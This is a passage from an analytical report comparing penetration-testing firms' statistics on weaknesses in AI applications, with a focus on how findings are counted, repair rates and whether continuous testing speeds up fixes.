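BreachLock also reports that every AI application it tested had at least one weakness from OWASP's list for language model applications. This figure counts weaknesses of any severity, including a missing limit on requests, so it is not necessarily worse than the 12.7%. The firm's figures for prompt injection are harder to use because it gives 28% as a share of applications in one place and as a share of findings in another, and elsewhere puts the share of applications at 42%.

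### Counting findings and counting tests

Cobalt and BreachLock count findings, while CyberCX counts tests. Nobody can average 32% and 50% into a general rate for AI applications, because the first is a share of weaknesses and the second a share of engagements. The two measures can even rank the same applications in opposite orders, as these invented results show:

| | AI applications | Web applications |
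|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10 | 10 |
| All findings | 50 | 200 |
| Severe findings | 16 | 24 |
| Share of findings that are severe | 32% | 12% |
| Tests with at least one severe finding | 3 | 8 |
| Share of tests with a severe finding | 30% | 80% |

The share of findings rated severe was nearly three times as high for the AI applications as for the web applications, and the AI tests' smaller number of minor findings raised that share. However, a much smaller share of the AI tests produced any severe findings, because those findings were concentrated in three applications.

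BreachLock rated only 0.04% of the findings in its internal network tests as critical, while CyberCX found severe weaknesses in most of its internal network tests. The two firms use different severity cut-offs, but the number of minor findings probably also contributes to the difference. BreachLock explains that large internal networks produce long lists of minor faults, such as bad security certificates, so serious faults make up a smaller share of the total.

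Firms also differ in which findings they record. CyberCX's totals work out to about nine findings per test, against BreachLock's 107. A firm that records every minor observation will report a low share of severe findings even if it finds the same serious flaws as its competitors. This may be why the severe share for AI applications is about 13 times the average in BreachLock's data but only 2.7 times the average in Cobalt's.

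All three firms find more serious weaknesses in AI applications than in their chosen comparison group. Their clients and methods differ, so this agreement is some evidence that the gap is real, but its size is much less certain.

### What clients have fixed

Cobalt is the main source on repairs, and its *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) gives several of its figures. Most of Cobalt's figures cover every kind of test, and the table separates out those that cover only AI applications.

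| Measure | Covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk findings fixed | AI applications only | 38%, up from 21% a year earlier |
| Median time to fix a high-risk finding | AI applications only | 36 days, up from 19 |
| High-risk findings fixed by the typical organisation | All tests | 86% |
| All findings fixed | All tests | 52% |
| Time for the median organisation to resolve high-risk findings | All tests | 39 days |
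| Time to fix half of high-risk findings | All tests | 10 days at the best organisations, 249 at the slowest |

The 38% is the lowest rate for any type of test. Comparing it with the 86% would be misleading, because the 86% describes a typical organisation, not all findings together. Suppose nine companies each fix nine of their ten high-risk findings, and a tenth company fixes 20 of its 100. The typical company has fixed 90% of its findings, but only 53% of all the findings are fixed.

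Application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs exchange data, are a better comparison. Cobalt's clients fixed 77% of the high-risk findings in their APIs. The gap was also large the previous year, when clients fixed 69% of serious findings across all tests and 21% of those in AI applications, according to SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025).

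The longer repair time may be good news. Cobalt argues that clients fixed the easy AI findings first and have now started on those that need changes to an application's design or help from a supplier. The rise in the repair rate supports this. However, Cobalt called the 19 days a mean in 2025 and a median in 2026, so the two times may not be comparable. The 36 days also cover only fixed findings, and more than half of the high-risk AI findings were still open.

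The figures of 10 and 249 days avoid that problem because they take unfixed findings into account. They are half-lives, Cobalt's term for the time an organisation takes to fix half of its high-risk findings. The half-life was 10 days for the fastest tenth of organisations and 249 days for the slowest tenth. Cobalt grouped the organisations by repair speed, so a large gap was inevitable. Some organisations may also be in the fastest group by luck, since one with only two high-risk findings reaches its half-life as soon as it fixes one.

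BreachLock's repair rates are far lower, at 4.3% of all findings and 5.3% of critical ones, across all types of test combined. A shorter period and many minor network findings could explain part of the difference from Cobalt's 52%, but not the low rate for critical findings. Many of BreachLock's clients may be fixing findings without recording it on its platform. If not, its clients are leaving nearly all their critical findings open.

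### Why AI findings stay open

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann attributes the low repair rate largely to faults in the models, which clients often cannot fix. That probably explains some of the unrepaired findings, but Cobalt's data suggest it doesn't explain all of them. In 2024 the most common finding in its AI tests was SQL injection, at 19.4%, compared with 11.5% for prompt injection. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely without changing the model.

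Prompt injection has since become Cobalt's most frequent AI finding, at 37.6%, which makes Ollmann's explanation more plausible. The change may also reflect testers looking harder for it, or a new way of classifying findings. Clients can still often fix the part of the application that lets an injection cause harm. CyberCX's testers repeatedly found applications that kept their data access rules in the model's prompt, where an attacker could override them. The shop had made the same mistake, and an engineer fixed it by adding an ownership check.

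Cobalt listed other causes in 2025, including a lack of expertise, security teams that join projects too late, and managers who accept the risk to launch sooner. Accepting a risk is a decision and should not count as neglect. The shop's results would be hard to classify. It fixed the lookup and reduced the injection problem, but a testing firm that records findings only as "fixed" or "not fixed" might leave the whole finding open.

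Some findings are too new to have been fixed. Suppose clients fix every high-risk finding exactly 60 days after a test. If 60% of the findings in the dataset are less than 60 days old, the repair rate will be 40%, even though clients will fix the rest within 60 days. AI testing has grown quickly enough for this to matter. CyberCX says customers used to ask about it a handful of times a year and now ask daily. But Cobalt's data cover five years, so newness is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

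To separate these causes, a firm would have to publish repair rates for findings of the same age and type. For example, it could report the share of missing permission checks that clients had fixed after 90 days in AI applications and in ordinary web applications. A large remaining gap would suggest that organisations handle AI findings worse. If the gap disappeared, the AI findings would probably just be newer or harder to fix.

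### The survey on deadlines

Cobalt also commissioned a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, in equal numbers, about their work on applications of every kind. Among executives, 57% said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing findings, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. Similarly, 77% of practitioners said that meeting deadlines was a struggle, compared with 37% of executives.

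These gaps are too large to be chance, but they do not prove that executives are wrong about their own staff. Some of the difference could come from the organisations themselves, unless both groups work at the same ones. People may also interpret "consistently" differently. An executive who sees a monthly average of 90% might say yes, while the engineer who handled the late tickets says no.

The test data give the practitioners some support. Cobalt says that many organisations aim to fix high-risk findings within seven days, but the median organisation takes 39. An executive can check their own organisation's repair time without a survey, because its tracker already records when each finding arrived and when its fix was released.

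### Bias in the samples

All three firms sell penetration tests, and Cobalt and BreachLock follow their figures with advice to buy more testing. This affects which numbers they emphasise and how they round them, but it does not make the counts false. CyberCX describes 29% of assessments as "around one in three". Cobalt says that two high-risk AI findings stay open for every one that clients fix, although a repair rate of 38.4% implies 1.6.

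Shadow AI Watch, a site that covers AI governance, also points out that CyberCX's data come only from organisations that pay for professional testing, and expects other organisations to do worse. That is plausible for organisations as a whole but less clear for individual applications. A company with ten AI assistants may have testers examine only the one that worries it most, and the figures would then overstate how bad the other nine are.

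Severity ratings also differ between scales. The shop's order leak ranged from Medium to Critical depending on the scale, so one firm might count it as severe while another did not. Comparisons within a single firm's data are more reliable, but testers may still rate an unfamiliar AI weakness more harshly than a familiar web one.

The results also depend on how hard the testers look and what tools they have. In the material for SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a course on testing AI systems, a tester describes retesting systems that a skilled person had tested a year earlier. With an AI agent searching the source code under human supervision, the team now commonly finds five critical flaws on the first day. A rising rate of severe findings may therefore reflect better testing rather than worse software. If firms use their newest methods mainly on AI applications, this could also widen the gap in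 severe findings between those applications and other software.

Small samples are also a problem. Three other services make up about three-quarters of CyberCX's work, so AI testing accounts for at most about a quarter. If the firm had carried out only 20 AI tests and found severe weaknesses in ten, the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 70%, and the true rate could be close to the 26% for web applications. With 200 tests and the same proportion of severe weaknesses, the interval would be 43% to 57%.

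### Whether continuous testing speeds up repair

Cobalt's main advice is to replace annual compliance testing with "programmatic" testing, which is continuous, guided by risk and part of normal development. It reports that 45% of organisations with such a programme fix critical findings within three days, compared with 10% of those that test mainly for compliance. Its claim that programmatic organisations are 4.5 times as likely to do so comes from these figures. Cobalt concludes that the gap between fast and slow organisations depends on structure, not spending.

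Continuous testing could well help. An engineer can repair a fault faster when told about it a week after the code was written than eleven months later. Findings also arrive a few at a time, and the testers are still available to answer questions and repeat an attack.

However, better-run organisations might both test continuously and fix things quickly. A company with automated releases, clear ownership of its code and enough engineers would probably have repaired the shop's lookup within days even if it tested once a year, and it is also more likely to want continuous testing. Similar budgets would not rule this out, because companies that spend the same amount on security can still differ in all these ways.

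Cyentia Institute reports that the fastest and slowest organisations start with about the same share of high-risk findings, which counts against the idea that the fast ones simply have safer software. But organisations with equal shares can have very different workloads, since 12% could mean three high-risk findings at one company and 300 at another. The share also doesn't show how difficult each repair is.

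Fast repairs could also lead companies to test more often. A company that has cleared its old findings has a reason to pay for another test, while one with 60 open tickets has little to gain from a longer list. Some of the difference may come from how firms record repairs. If an engineer fixes a fault on the fifth day but the testers don't confirm the fix until the next annual test, the record may show a repair time of a year. Continuous testing would shorten the recorded time even if the engineer worked no faster.

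Another weakness in Cobalt's evidence is that the division into programmatic and compliance-driven organisations probably comes from the survey, since records of tests would not normally show why a client buys them. If respondents also estimated their own repair times, an optimistic executive could report both an excellent programme and fast repairs. The survey's results on deadlines show how widely executives and practitioners can disagree about repair times.

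Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) compares "strategic leaders", who set three-day deadlines and meet them 45% of the time, with ad hoc teams, who fix findings within three days 6% of the time. This comparison mixes the effect of frequent testing with that of strict deadlines, though a company could set a three-day deadline for critical findings without buying more tests.

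Liam O'Shannessy directs testing in the Australian state of Victoria for CyberCX, which sells penetration tests. In the firm's *Your top questions answered about the 2026 Hack Report* (2026), he says he would love to recommend more of them, but that organisations also have to patch faster, choose suppliers that can deliver fixes quickly, and design systems that limit the damage from a successful attack. On the present evidence, continuous testing goes together with faster repair and probably causes some of it, but the 4.5 figure should not be read as the size of the effect.

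### Data that would settle it

A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. A testing firm could take clients who now test once a year and give a random half of them continuous testing at no extra cost, with both groups keeping their existing deadlines. If 40% of organisations normally fix their first high-risk finding within 30 days, a trial with about 100 in each group would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 60%. Cobalt has tested nearly 3,000 organisations, so it could probably recruit enough.

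The trial would need to measure repair time from the day a client receives a finding to the day it releases the fix, with testers confirming later that the fix works. That would prevent frequent retests from making repairs look faster than they are. The trial should also follow every finding for the same period, such as 180 days.

If a trial is impractical, a firm could compare each client's repair times before and after it switches to continuous testing with those of similar clients that have not yet switched. This would remove lasting differences between organisations, such as their size or the quality of their engineers. The firm would also have to record other changes that coincide with the switch, such as a new head of security hiring five engineers that month, because the comparison would not remove their effects.

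For AI applications, the records would also need to show whether the client or the model provider could make the repair, and whether the client had fixed the weakness, reduced it or accepted the risk. The shop's two tickets would then show one weakness fixed in six days and another reduced in 25.
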